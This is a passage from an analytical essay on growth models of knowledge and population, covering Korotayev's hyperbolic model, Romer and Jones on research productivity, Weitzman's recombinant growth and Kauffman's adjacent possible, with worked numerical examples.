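K is his symbol for the stock of knowledge or technology, and b·K is the number of people the Earth can support with it. The first equation expresses Malthus's idea that population grows only while it is below that ceiling. The second assumes that more people means more potential inventors. Each person raises the stock by a percentage rather than a fixed amount, so productivity is c·K. Population settles at a constant fraction of the ceiling, about 95 per cent with Korotayev's values for 1650 to 1962, and is then proportional to knowledge. With φ, λ and γ all equal to 1, the combined exponent is 2, and population follows dN/dt = c·N².

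Korotayev chose c to minimise the squared errors. The model then accounts for 99.78 per cent of the variation in world population between 1650 and 1962, and 99.66 per cent from 500 BCE to 1962. Between 10,000 and 500 BCE it still accounts for 96.4 per cent, but only with a c nearly eight times as large as after 500 BCE. He attributes the fall in c to a radical transformation of the links between societies in the first millennium BCE, when ironworking spread from the Atlantic to the Pacific within a few centuries. But closer contact should have raised c, because it would have carried each invention to more people. If the estimates are taken at face value, each person added a smaller percentage to knowledge in the later period, as one would expect if φ were below 1.

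A good fit to population cannot distinguish constant from linear productivity. Hyperbolic population growth follows dN/dt = κ·N². Cumulative input S grows by N each year, so dN/dS = κ·N, and population rises exponentially with the person-years lived so far. The population record therefore determines only S. Calculating the stock of knowledge from S also requires the productivity function w(q), and any form of w(q) can fit the record if it is paired with a suitable response of population to knowledge.

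| Productivity | Population response that gives a hyperbola | When population rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, w = c | N ∝ exp(κ·q/c) | q rises by a fixed amount |
| φ = ½, w = c·√q | N ∝ exp(2κ·√q/c) | √q rises by a fixed amount |
| Linear, w = c·q | N ∝ q^(κ/c) | q rises by a fixed factor |
| Quadratic, w = c·q² | N ∝ exp(−κ/(c·q)) | 1/q falls by a fixed amount |

Dolgonosov's model is the first row and Korotayev's is the third, with κ equal to c. The two models imply very different growth in knowledge. World population rose from about 300 million two thousand years ago to 3 billion in 1960. On Korotayev's assumptions, the stock of knowledge also rose about tenfold. On Dolgonosov's, people added as much knowledge over the same period as they had while the population grew from 30 million to 300 million. That seems wrong for knowledge measured by something like books or patents,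 but his stock includes knowledge of every kind, and nobody has measurements of it going back that far.

Court and McIsaac (2020), in *A Representation of the World Population Dynamics for Integrated Assessments Models*, argue more generally that the knowledge variables in Dolgonosov's 2016 model and Okuducu and Aral's model hardly correspond to any real-world data, which casts doubt on the calibration and the projections. The criticism is fair for the long historical fits. Dolgonosov replied in 2025 by calibrating productivity on counts of patents, articles and books, and concluded that constant productivity becomes a poor approximation as one approaches the 1980s.

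*Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) derives the hyperbola without a knowledge variable. It assumes a "force of procreation" that is constant per person and makes the percentage growth rate proportional to the total force, so twice the people means twice the growth rate. It is hard to see why a family should have more children because there are more people elsewhere, and knowledge that spreads between societies is a better explanation. But both explanations give the same population curve, so the reason to prefer knowledge has to come from evidence about inventions and food supply.

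### Okuducu and Aral's comparison of productivity functions

Okuducu and Aral tried their four forms of productivity in a population model whose carrying capacity, the number of people the Earth can support over the long run, depends on knowledge. Their approach stems from an old disagreement, which *Climate change and persistent high temperatures* (Aral, 2014) puts into equations. Malthus thought the capacity was limited, while the Marquis de Condorcet expected inventions to overcome every limit. Population accelerates towards infinity if each additional person raises the capacity by more than one person, grows exponentially if each raises it by exactly one, and levels off if each raises it by less than one.

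In Okuducu and Aral's models, people produce knowledge at the rate w(q)·N, and the accumulated knowledge changes the carrying capacity, which limits how far the population N can grow. The models need only two calibrated parameters, which they regard as an advantage for prediction because there is less to adjust. The models project that population will peak at around 8 to 12 billion within the next century and then decline, at rates that differ between the models. The decline comes from environmental degradation, which they treat as a result of technological development. In a scenario with a lower level of technology, which they identify with environmentally friendly technologies, population stays high for several centuries.

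It is hard to tell how much the choice of w(q) contributed to these differences, because the abstract gives one range for all the models. It omits the peak and rate of decline under each productivity function, as well as the values of the two parameters. Only subscribers can read the full paper, so other readers cannot check whether, say, the exponential form produced the 12 billion or the 8 billion. The list of functions is also slightly uncertain. Dolgonosov named the four forms in 2025, but in 2020 he counted five and gave the linear one as w = a·q + b, with a equal to b. In that version, productivity rises less than in proportion to the stock of knowledge, as in Dolgonosov's fit to patents.

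Some of the effect follows from the structure of such a model. If population always stays close to a capacity that depends only on q, the peak population is the highest value of that capacity. Faster productivity brings the peak sooner and makes the later decline steeper, but doesn't change the peak's height. A spread of 8 to 12 billion would then have to come from something else, such as delays in how population responds, separate calibration of each form, or the different definitions of capacity that Okuducu and Aral also compared.

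When more knowledge leads to fewer people, γ is negative, which can offset even strongly increasing returns. With φ = 2, λ = 1 and a workforce that shrinks as q^(−1.5), the combined exponent is only 0.5. Knowledge then follows the same kind of decelerating path as it would with a fixed workforce and φ = 0.5, and does not reach the singularity that quadratic productivity would otherwise produce.

### Why the loop broke

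World population stopped following the hyperbola in the 1960s. Golosovsky finds that the percentage growth rate rose in line with population until there were about 3 billion people, peaked at about 2.1 per cent in 1962 and then fell steadily.

Biological limits on population growth would eventually have ended the hyperbolic trend anyway. Korotayev's first equation puts no limit on how fast a population can grow when there is room for it. Golosovsky examines similar models with a maximum growth rate, r, and shows that population approaches exponential growth at that rate once the capacity expands quickly enough. Under linear productivity, knowledge would then have grown doubly exponentially, without a singularity. He estimates r at 2 to 3 per cent a year from population recoveries after disasters such as the Second World War, so world population growth was already close to the maximum in 1962.

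A biological limit explains why population growth stopped accelerating, but growth slowed down because people had fewer children. Golosovsky notes that women's education and fertility are strongly and inversely related, and describes an extension by Korotayev and two colleagues in which population growth falls as the literate share of the population rises. In that model, population levels off while income above subsistence keeps growing exponentially. The population prediction is reasonable, but the income prediction fails. Growth in this surplus income peaked at about 4 per cent, at roughly the same time as population growth, and then declined. Under the model's linear productivity, it should have accelerated further because the number of people was still rising.

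Court and McIsaac make birth and death rates fall as gross world product, the total output of the world economy, rises. Their model reproduces world population from 1950 to 2015 with output as the only outside input. In their simulations, a sudden economic collapse raises births by more than deaths and leaves a larger, younger population. They concede that this follows from assuming that people would return to the birth and death rates of earlier, poorer decades. But the data they fit show that greater wealth goes with fewer births in modern economies, the reverse of the Malthusian link.

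Dolgonosov (2026), in *Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era*, instead attributes the departure from the hyperbola to a rise in productivity. He writes an equation for total knowledge production that does not include w(q), then divides production by productivity to get population. If each person produces more, fewer people account for the same total, so population grows more slowly. The algebra is correct, but falling fertility is the more convincing explanation. Dolgonosov's derivation does not explain why parents would have fewer children, and its timing is doubtful because he dates the change in productivity to around the 1980s, well after population growth had peaked.

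Environmental limits also slow knowledge production. In Dolgonosov's 2016 model, this effect strengthens as knowledge accumulates, so the population that the world can sustain falls. He defines efficiency as the share of technological knowledge in all new knowledge, and estimates it at no more than 0.1. If efficiency stays at that level, population peaks at 9 billion in the middle of this century and declines to 5 billion or lower over several centuries. Keeping population within 10 per cent of the peak would require an efficiency of 0.31, and avoiding any decline would require 1.

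Dolgonosov's 2020 model adds global warming and the loss of knowledge. Only knowledge in active use supports people, and it stays active for a time proportional to the population. At equilibrium, active knowledge is therefore proportional to the population squared, so halving the population eventually leaves a quarter of the active knowledge. Population decline can thus reduce knowledge, which reduces the population further. In about 90 scenarios, civilisation ends up either with more than 10 billion people or extinct, and Dolgonosov places the present world on the boundary between these outcomes. Aral's 2014 climate model is similarly unstable. Under one projection of lasting warming, population collapses after about 2100 in all four of his cases, but lowering the projected temperatures by 10 per cent stabilises three of them. Aral writes that such forecasts are "more a matter of faith than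 a fact", because there is no way to validate them. Since small changes in a parameter can switch the outcome, these models are not much use for predicting whether the population will survive.

Bradshaw and colleagues (2026) rely less on theory. They divide the population record into a "facilitation phase" and a later negative phase, and fit a standard ecological growth model to each. Extending the negative phase gives a peak of 11.7 to 12.4 billion people between 2067 and 2076. The fit to the facilitation phase gives a maximum of 2.5 billion, which the Earth might be able to maintain. The negative phase correlates strongly with global temperature, ecological footprint and total emissions. But all these series trend over the same decades, and fertility also fell then, so the correlation is weak evidence that the environment caused the slowdown in population growth.

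Without population growth, the research workforce can still expand if a larger share of people do research. That depends on funding, and more knowledge does not automatically fund more researchers. Suppose a country always spends 3 per cent of its income on researchers' salaries. If new knowledge doubles everyone's income, the research budget doubles, but so do the salaries, so the country employs as many researchers as before and γ is zero. For γ to be positive, the country has to keep raising the share it spends, and Dolgonosov points out in his 2026 paper that investment in knowledge cannot exceed a certain percentage of GDP.

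Suppose the country in the worked example has a constant population of 10,000, which limits the number of researchers. That number rises from 100 to 10,000 by year 314, when knowledge is growing by 4.6 per cent a year. From then on the workforce is fixed and only φ = 0.5 matters, so the growth rate halves in the next 43 years and the singularity otherwise due in year 400 does not happen.

Equipment is less subject to this limit, because its price need not rise with wages. A richer country that spends a constant share of its income on instruments and computers can buy more of them, as in Johansen and Sornette's case with capital. How far this can replace a growing workforce depends on how much research the equipment can do without additional people. AI systems that work as researchers could therefore restore the feedback.

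## Why might productivity stay constant, or rise no faster than knowledge?

How much a researcher gains from a larger stock of knowledge depends partly on how much of it one person can use. No chemist has read more than a small fraction of the chemical literature. If each researcher uses a small selection of what is known, and that selection stays the same size as the literature grows, then doubling the literature won't necessarily speed up anyone's next discovery. This is the basic argument for constant productivity, the form used in Dolgonosov's 2016 model of world population.

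Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, turn limited access into a formula. They assume that a researcher can reach q^m items out of a stock of q, with m between 0 and 1. If m is ½, a researcher reaches about 32 items when the stock is 1,000 and 63 when it is 4,000, so the share within reach falls from 3.2 per cent to 1.6. New ideas come from combining old ones. Each item can be in a combination or out of it, which gives 2^(q^m) possible combinations, about 3 billion in the first case and 11 billion billion in the second. Most of them are useless or already known. In the limiting case of the model, discoveries rise only with the logarithm of the number of combinations, and that logarithm is proportional to q^m. Productivity is then

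w = c·q^m

so the knowledge exponent φ is simply m. In the example, productivity doubles while the stock quadruples. At m = 0 a researcher reaches a fixed number of items and productivity is constant, while at m = 1 everything is within reach and productivity is linear. Agrawal and colleagues keep m strictly between these ends. The result depends heavily on the logarithm. If discoveries instead rose as any fixed power of the number of combinations, productivity would eventually outgrow every power of the stock.

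Researchers who use only a small share of knowledge can still become more productive as the stock grows, because they have better options to choose from. An astronomer today uses a handful of instruments, as Galileo did, but chooses them from a far better range. For productivity to stay constant, what researchers select must get no better as the stock grows, or something else must exactly offset the improvement. Neither seems likely over long periods, so constant productivity is more convincing as an approximation than as a law.

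### Romer's case for linear productivity

The best-known linear model is in Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), which measures knowledge as the number of designs for new producer goods. Unlike a design, a skill such as the ability to add belongs to one person, takes as much work to teach to the second pupil as to the first, and is lost when that person dies.

In the model, a researcher's output of new designs is proportional to both their human capital (education and training) and the part of the existing stock they can access. Romer assumes that everyone has free access to the whole stock. A patent on a widget prevents other people from making widgets, but they can still study the patent application and learn something that helps them design a "wodget". Adding up over all researchers, each weighted by human capital, gives the linear form, w = c·q.

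Free access does not by itself make productivity linear. Even if everyone could read everything, doubling the stock of knowledge might make them only 41 per cent more productive. Romer treats linearity as a separate assumption, and writes that unbounded growth is "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He chose linearity partly for convenience. Skilled people in the model can work in research or manufacturing, and their productivity in manufacturing rises in proportion to the number of designs. If research productivity rose more slowly, people would move into manufacturing and growth would slow. With φ equal to 1, productivity rises at the same rate in both, the division of people between them stays constant, and the model has a simple solution with steady growth. Romer also saw no evidence in recent history that opportunities for research were diminishing. He argued, too, that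 what happens at stocks far above the present one has very little effect on his question of how other variables influence growth.

Growth in the model is proportional to the human capital employed in research, so a research subsidy permanently raises growth, as in any linear model. A subsidy for buying machines does not, because it raises the value of skilled people equally in manufacturing and research. Romer concedes that this exact cancellation depends on his choice of functions. He also concludes that markets support too little research, because inventors receive nothing when their designs help later researchers and can capture only part of the designs' value to manufacturers.

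A country's size matters too, but through its total human capital rather than its population. Romer's formula for long-run growth is

g = (δH − Λρ) / (Λσ + 1)

where H is total human capital and δ is the productivity parameter in research. People discount the future at the rate ρ, σ measures their reluctance to shift consumption between years, and Λ is a constant that depends on the technology of production. Suppose Λ and σ are both 1 and ρ is 2 per cent. A country with δH of 6 per cent then grows by 2 per cent a year, with a third of its human capital in research. Doubling its human capital raises growth to 5 per cent, because the share in research also rises, to 42 per cent. If δH is 2 per cent or less, nobody does research and growth is zero, since the rewards come too late to justify the cost. A large population with little education could be in that position. For this reason Romer thinks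 that a big domestic market, such as China's or India's, is no substitute for trade with the rest of the world.

Romer kept total human capital fixed. If it grows, his equation makes the growth rate itself rise without limit.

### Jones's alternative and the mechanisms behind it

In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, Jones (1995) objected that growth in industrialised countries had not risen with the number of researchers in this way. Abdih and Joutz report that the number of scientists and engineers in research and development in the United States rose from about 100,000 in 1950 to about a million in 1997, while TFP growth fluctuated around 1.4 per cent a year. Under Romer's equation, this tenfold increase would have raised TFP growth from 1.4 per cent to roughly 14 per cent a year. Jones kept the idea that firms and researchers generate growth, but modified the equation to allow φ below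 1, which leads to the steady-growth formula of semi-endogenous theory.

The exponent φ combines several effects of knowledge on research. If each effect multiplies productivity by some power of the stock of knowledge, φ is the sum of those powers. Suppose, for illustration, that better tools contribute 0.9, the exhaustion of easy ideas −0.4 and longer training −0.2. Then φ is 0.3, and doubling the stock raises productivity by 23 per cent, although two of the three effects reduce it. A convincing account of one obstacle therefore cannot establish that φ is negative, or even small.

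**Easy ideas come first.** Researchers try the most promising approaches first, so later discoveries take more work. Jones's analogy of a fishing pond is slightly misleading because a pond with Q fish limits the total catch. If catches are proportional to the fish that remain, productivity is c·(Q − q), where q is the number already caught, and it falls to zero when the pond is empty. The power form puts no limit on the stock of knowledge, even when φ is negative. With φ at −1 and a fixed workforce, the stock keeps doubling, but each doubling takes four times as long as the previous one.

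Ideas are unlikely to run out completely. Jones points out that 20 steps can be put in order in more than two billion billion ways, and that someone who had tried one order every second since the universe began would have got through less than a fifth of them. Many combinations may be useless, though, and Jones repeats George Akerlof's question of how many are like chicken ice cream. Easy ideas can run out first even if the total supply is enormous, provided that researchers have some skill at finding the good ones. In the late 1990s, Samuel Kortum and Paul Segerstrom built growth models in which ideas become steadily harder to find, but an average idea still improves productivity by a given percentage. A growing number of researchers then finds a constant number of ideas a year, and the economy still grows exponentially. The models can explain why American inventors received about as many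 patents a year in 1990 as in 1910.

**Training takes longer.** A new researcher has to learn what others already know. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2008), Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the growth model) argues that to stand on the shoulders of giants, as Newton put it, a person must first climb their backs, and the climb gets longer as knowledge accumulates. Researchers can study for longer, which leaves less of their lives for research, or specialise more narrowly, which makes them depend on colleagues. His example of specialisation is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn the design into a working chip, so they needed Federico Faggin.

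Benjamin Jones measured these responses using 2.1 million American patents granted between 1975 and 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, with increases in all 36 fields of technology he examined. Solo inventors became less likely to change fields between patents, which suggests they were specialising. He also found birth dates for about 56,000 inventors by matching names and postcodes on a public website. Among people who first appeared in the data after 1985, at ages from 25 to 35, the average age at first invention rose by 0.66 years per decade. The inventors with known ages were not a random sample, but controlling for the observable differences barely changed the trend.

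Team size seems to matter more than the age at which inventors start. If that age rises by 0.66 years per decade, inventors would start about 1.7 years later after 25 years, losing less than 5 per cent of a 35-year career. If each patent's credit is divided equally among its inventors, the rise in team size cuts patents per inventor by about 26 per cent. This assumes that inventors take part in new patents as often as before, which fits Benjamin Jones's finding that the gap between an inventor's patents did not lengthen. The 26 per cent figure is too high if larger teams produce more valuable patents.

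The lost years matter more if people are most creative when young. Benjamin Jones (2008) found in *Age and Great Invention* that over a century, Nobel Prize winners and great inventors became especially unproductive at younger ages and did not make up for it after middle age.

Benjamin Jones compared fields by how much earlier knowledge lies behind their patents, which he estimated by counting the patents each one cites, the patents those cite, and so on. Fields with more earlier knowledge had larger teams and narrower specialists, but inventors in all fields made their first invention at about the same age. His explanation is that people would avoid a field that required longer training for the same expected income, so total training evens out across fields, and people in fields with more to learn specialize more narrowly. In his model, a growing population also encourages longer education,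 because inventions sell to a larger market. The rising age at first invention is therefore not a pure measure of the burden of knowledge.

In this model, the burden of knowledge slows growth in much the same way as the exhaustion of easy ideas, but the two have different remedies. Better search tools and clearer textbooks can help researchers reach the frontier sooner, and a new theory sometimes spares students from learning several old ones, but none of these replaces the easy discoveries already made. Agrawal and colleagues make the same distinction when they treat search technology as a way to raise m.

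**Earlier results serve as tools.** This raises φ. Romer compares an engineer today with one who had the same amount of education a century ago. The modern engineer is more productive because other people have solved so many design problems since. Microscopes and X-ray crystallography let researchers ask questions that had been out of reach.

Even if tools improve with knowledge, productivity may rise more slowly than knowledge does. If experiments take half of a researcher's time and thinking takes the other half, making experiments instantaneous only doubles productivity. Further improvements in equipment then add nothing, and the exponent for this effect falls towards zero. The exponent can stay near 1 only if knowledge keeps speeding up every step that takes appreciable time, including thinking.

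### The knife-edge objection

With a fixed workforce, the power form gives steady exponential growth only if φ is exactly 1. The economist Robert Solow wrote in 1994 that one would have to "believe in the tooth fairy to expect that kind of luck" (quoted in Dalgaard and Kreiner, 2003, *Endogenous Growth*). He was writing mainly about models in which capital has constant returns, but other economists soon made the same criticism of Romer's research equation.

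In practice, whether φ is close to 1 matters much more than whether it is exactly 1. If growth starts at 1 per cent a year, it takes 10,000 years to halve when φ is 0.99, 1,000 years when φ is 0.9 and 200 years when φ is 0.5. For values near 1, Romer was right that assumptions about the far future hardly affect the present. After a century, growth would still be 0.91 per cent with φ at 0.9, but it would have fallen to 0.25 per cent with φ at −2, Charles Jones's rough figure for the United States economy.

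Jones generalises the objection. Any model with sustained exponential growth contains some quantity whose yearly increase is proportional to its own level, and economists differ over which quantity it is. Solow's model assumes that technology grows by a constant percentage. Others choose physical capital, human capital or ideas. Jones asks whether doubling each quantity would double its yearly increase if people behaved as before, which would mean an exponent of 1. Physical capital's share of income suggests an exponent of about a third. He suspects that ten hours of study a week add about as much skill for a beginner as for an expert, which would make the exponent for skills zero. He sees little intuition or evidence that the exponent for ideas is exactly 1. He chooses population, because twice as many people have about twice as many children.

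The assumption that births are proportional to population is the most natural of these, but it does not guarantee growth, because births can still fall short of deaths, as Jones acknowledges. Dalgaard and Kreiner worried about this because, when they wrote, the United Nations expected the G7 countries to have about as many people in 2050 as in 1998.

### How far does the reply succeed?

Dalgaard and Kreiner reply that productivity need not be proportional to knowledge at every level of the stock. They look at the marginal product of knowledge in research, the extra yearly output of new ideas from one more unit of knowledge. If the marginal product settles at a positive constant as the stock grows, a fixed workforce can sustain exponential growth forever. Before then, research may have decreasing returns to knowledge, increasing returns, or first one and then the other.

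The straight line that Dolgonosov fitted to patents has this property. With 100 researchers, a starting stock of 1 and w = 0.00005 + 0.00005·q, growth is 1 per cent at first and falls to 0.75 per cent when the stock has doubled and 0.55 per cent when it has grown tenfold. Growth approaches 0.5 per cent but never falls below it, because the part of productivity proportional to the stock produces that much growth by itself.

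Dalgaard and Kreiner's own example is an equation in which knowledge and researchers can partly replace each other:

dq/dt = [(a·q)^r + (b·N)^r]^(1/r)

Knowledge and researchers are close substitutes if r is positive and poor ones if r is negative. With r negative, each researcher's output approaches a fixed limit, b, however much is already known. Productivity becomes constant, and knowledge can keep growing exponentially only if the number of researchers does. With r positive, growth declines to the rate a and stays there, whatever happens to the population. This proves that decreasing returns are compatible with perpetual growth, but the growth doesn't depend on researchers. If N is zero, the equation becomes dq/dt = a·q, so knowledge still grows at the same long-run rate.

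Their general argument, which does not depend on that example, shows that critics usually overstate the objection, because a model needn't have φ equal to 1 at every level of knowledge. If research consists of many activities and productivity in one of them rises in proportion to total knowledge, that activity will eventually outweigh those with lower exponents. However, the overall elasticity of productivity must still approach exactly 1 as knowledge grows. In the patent example it is 0.5 at the start and 0.91 after a tenfold rise in the stock. Growth would eventually fade if it settled at 0.99, and knowledge would reach infinity if it settled at 1.01, a possibility that Dalgaard and Kreiner exclude by assumption.

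Dalgaard and Kreiner also appeal to intuition, asking why a new piece of information should be completely unproductive just because infinitely many others exist. But a declining marginal product does not make new information useless at any stock of knowledge that people will actually reach. With φ at ½, each new result still raises productivity a little, and productivity rises without limit, yet the growth rate tends to zero. They also doubt that anyone could estimate from data how well knowledge substitutes for researchers, and add that the answer might change at larger stocks. Their reply shows that endogenous growth is more than a mathematical oddity, but gives little reason to expect it.

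### Why a textbook would restrict φ to at most 1

Robert Barro and Xavier Sala-i-Martin's graduate textbook *Economic Growth* restricts φ to at most 1. This suits growth theory's usual method of looking for a path on which everything grows at a constant rate. Households in these models plan their spending by adding up the discounted satisfaction they expect from all future years. With φ above 1 and a constant workforce, the singularity rules out a constant-growth path, and households cannot plan beyond the singularity. Even Romer's steady growth needs a condition to keep the sum of discounted satisfaction finite. Jones likewise assumes φ below 1 to obtain a stable path.

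These are good reasons for a modeller to avoid φ above 1, but they are not evidence about research. As a factual claim, the restriction means that doubling what people know never more than doubles what a researcher can add. That could be false for a time without knowledge becoming infinite in finite time. Suppose productivity is w = c·q²/(q + 9), which has increasing returns throughout but is almost quadratic at small stocks and almost linear at large ones. If a fixed workforce makes knowledge grow by 1 per cent a year when the stock is 1, growth rises to 5 per cent when the stock reaches 9 and levels off just below 10 per cent. Dalgaard and Kreiner include a curve of this type among their possible cases.

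Convenience therefore justifies restricting only what happens as the stock of knowledge grows without limit, whereas the textbook's restriction applies at every level of the stock. An economist who imposes it before looking at data rules out a period of increasing returns by assumption. Proportional productivity has fallen in many fields, which supports the restriction as a description of recent decades, though Abdih and Joutz estimated from American patents that φ is 1 or higher.

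## Why might productivity rise faster than knowledge?

The main argument for a φ above 1 is that new ideas combine old ones. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Charles Jones, 2022) gives the example of Gutenberg's printing press, which combined movable type, paper, ink, advances in metallurgy and a wine press. The number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of ideas, since q ideas form q·(q−1)/2 pairs and 2^q subsets of any size.

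| Ideas | Pairs | Subsets |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,048,576 |
| 40 | 780 | about 1.1 trillion |

Doubling the stock of ideas roughly quadruples the number of pairs, which suggests the quadratic form, w = c·q². Adding a single idea doubles the number of subsets, which suggests the exponential form, with a equal to 0.69.

But the table counts possible combinations, and researchers may never try most of them. Suppose a chemist can test 100 mixtures a year and one in 100 is useful. She finds one useful mixture a year whether there are 190 possible mixtures or a million, so her productivity is constant. For pairs to make productivity quadratic, a researcher with twice as many ideas must test four times as many pairs, or each test must be four times as likely to find a useful one. For subsets to make it exponential, going from 10 ideas to 20 must make the researcher about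 1,000 times as productive.

Combination is common. Jones cites a study of American patents in which the share based on a new combination of existing technologies rose from half in the 1800s to more than three quarters in recent decades. Teng (2025), in *Innovation through Recombination*, split patented anti-allergic drugs into functional groups, the chemical building blocks that determine how a molecule behaves. Of the new drugs from 1990 to 2010, 79 per cent recombined groups from earlier drugs, and 13 per cent introduced a new group. In the growth model that Teng fitted to these data, removing recombination cuts growth by 80 per cent at first, and growth eventually falls to zero because new groups become ever harder to find. With recombination, growth continues but doesn't accelerate without limit.

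### Weitzman: more combinations than anyone can test

Martin Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, compared research to an agricultural station that cross-pollinates plant varieties to breed better ones. A researcher pairs two existing ideas, spends money developing the pair and sometimes gets a useful new idea, which researchers can then pair with every other idea. Edison combined thousands of materials with the rest of his light bulb before he found one that worked as a filament. Later inventors combined the bulb with other things to make desk lamps and headlights.

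The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives a numerical example of this process. It starts with 100 ideas, which make 4,950 pairs. If researchers test every pair and 1 per cent are useful, they gain 49 ideas. The resulting 149 ideas make 11,026 pairs, of which 6,076 are new, and the new pairs yield another 61 ideas. Growth looks roughly exponential for a while, but between periods 5 and 6 the stock of ideas grows more than ninefold.

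Whether the number of ideas explodes depends on the starting stock. When there are q ideas, each new idea creates about q new pairs. If 1 per cent of those pairs are useful, a new idea leads to more than one further idea only when q is above 100. If the same process starts with 50 ideas, it runs out of untested pairs at about 90 ideas.

Weitzman's main point is that testing costs money. In the essay's example, each test costs $1 million. If the United States had spent its entire 2020 output of $21 trillion on research, it could have tested 21 million pairs in a year. That is more than enough for the roughly 1.6 million untested pairs in period 5, but not for the more than 150 million in period 6.

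Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, set out the mechanism in equations. Let H be the number of new pairs, or hybrids, that appear in a period. The economy spends a share s of its output Y on research, so each hybrid receives sY/H. The probability π that a hybrid succeeds rises with this spending, though less and less steeply. The number of useful new ideas is therefore

H · π(sY/H)

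To illustrate the effect of a glut of hybrids, suppose the research budget is fixed at 1,000 and π(x) = x/(x + 10), where x is the spending on each hybrid.

| New hybrids | Spending on each | Chance of success | Useful ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 50% | 50 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 9.1% | 91 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.99% | 99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.01% | 100 |

Going from 100 hybrids to 10,000 barely doubles the number of useful ideas, and going to a million adds almost nothing. When spending per hybrid is very small, π is close to a constant times sY/H, so H cancels and new ideas are proportional to the budget. Spending per hybrid always becomes this small in the long run. If ideas grow at a steady rate, the number of new pairs rises roughly as the square of the stock, while output cannot outgrow the stock, so spending per hybrid keeps falling.

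Research productivity per unit of spending therefore ends up constant in Weitzman's model, even though the number of possible combinations of ideas explodes. Growth remains exponential because more ideas raise output, which pays for testing more combinations. In terms of the combined exponent, φ is 0 and research input rises in proportion to knowledge.

This result depends on each test costing a fixed amount of goods. If the cost is mainly researchers' time, and wages rise with output, a constant share of output buys the same number of tests every year and knowledge grows linearly. Weitzman also considered changes in the difficulty of combining ideas. Growth can stop if combining them gets harder, and a singularity can appear if it gets easier.

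Tsur and Zemel treat research spending as a choice. A sufficiently rich economy eventually spends a constant share on research, as Weitzman had assumed. An economy with too little capital may do no research and stagnate, however many untested pairs it has.

### Jones: the best of 2^n recipes

In Weitzman's model, ideas are either useful or useless. Jones lets them differ in quality and assumes that people use only the best one. An idea is a recipe that includes or leaves out each of n ingredients, so there are K = 2^n recipes. The quality of each recipe is an independent draw from a probability distribution.

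After K draws, the chance that the next one beats the record is about 1/K. Suppose quality has an exponential distribution, so that the probability of exceeding x is exp(−x). This is a thin tail, meaning that very good recipes are extremely rare. Setting exp(−x) equal to 1/K gives the typical quality of the best recipe:

best quality ≈ log K = log(2^n) ≈ 0.69·n

With 10 ingredients, the best of 1,024 recipes has a quality of about 6.9. With 20 ingredients, the best of about a million recipes has a quality of about 13.9. Doubling the ingredients therefore multiplies the number of recipes by about a thousand but only doubles the quality of the best one. If each researcher adds a fixed number of ingredients a year, quality rises by a fixed amount per researcher, so productivity is constant again. Exponential growth in Jones's model comes from a growing population of researchers, who process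 an exponentially growing number of ingredients.

The shape of the tail determines the form of w. The table treats the best quality as the knowledge stock, q, and shows how much one more ingredient raises q.

| Tail of the quality distribution | Best of 2^n recipes grows as | Productivity per ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | √n | proportional to 1/q (φ = −1) |
| Exponential | n | constant (φ = 0) |
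| Pareto, x^(−b) | 2^(n/b) | linear (φ = 1) |
| Log-Pareto, (log x)^(−b) | exp(2^(n/b)) | q·log q |

In a Pareto distribution, outstanding recipes are much less rare, but productivity still rises only in proportion to the stock. Increasing returns require an even thicker tail. One example is the log-Pareto tail, which Jones mentions as the one that would reproduce Romer's steady growth from a constant number of draws per year. With this tail, 2^n draws give the q·log q form, which has increasing returns but no singularity. The number of combinations therefore does not imply increasing returns without an assumption about how good the best combinations are.

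The model also seems to understate the work of testing recipes. Adding a 41st ingredient gives researchers another 1.1 trillion recipes to judge. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* points out that Jones in effect treats this sorting as effortless and counts only the work of developing promising recipes. The essay quotes the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who thought that useless combinations never enter an inventor's mind. Experienced researchers clearly do discard many bad ideas without effort, but it is hard to believe that this ability doubles with every new ingredient.

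If every recipe takes the same effort to test, progress slows sharply. Beating a quality of 10 then takes about 22,000 trials on average, and beating 20 takes about 485 million. Productivity is proportional to exp(−q), the exponential form with a negative exponent.

Jones offers some evidence for thin tails. Improvements drawn from a thin tail are small, so steady growth needs a rising number of them each year, whereas the Pareto tail in Kortum's model implies a constant number. Jones finds that yearly numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and academic papers have risen substantially. For patents, the rise depends on the period, since American inventors received about 40,000 a year in 1915, 1950 and 1985.

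### The theory of the adjacent possible

The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for everything that is one step away from what already exists. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, study an equation for how a collection of objects, such as tools or patents, expands into this space:

M(t+1) = (1 − μ)·M(t) + Σ αᵢ · [number of ways to choose i objects from M(t)]

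M is the number of objects, μ is the share that disappears at each step, and αᵢ is the probability that a combination of i objects yields a new one. The sum runs from pairs to the whole collection. If nothing disappears and every combination succeeds, two objects become 3, then 7, then 127, then about 10^38.

With a small α, the collection hardly changes for a long time and then explodes. If α is 0.0001 for combinations of every size, the explosion comes after 7,800 steps when the collection starts with two objects and after 20 when it starts with ten. Each new object at least doubles the number of possible combinations, so each wait for a new object is at most half as long as the one before, and the total wait is less than twice the first.

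As with Ord's rounds of research, the number of objects stays finite at every step but diverges in continuous time. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) derives the time to divergence, which is proportional to 2^(−M)/α, where M is the starting number of objects, so one extra object at the start halves the wait. The continuous equation has the same form as the one for exponential productivity with a fixed workforce.

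*A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (2018), by Roger Koppl, Kauffman and two colleagues, applies the idea to the Industrial Revolution. On their account, people who tinker at random with the things around them and notice what works will eventually set off an explosion of new goods, whatever their institutions. The theory explains why this had to happen somewhere, but not why it happened in eighteenth-century Britain.

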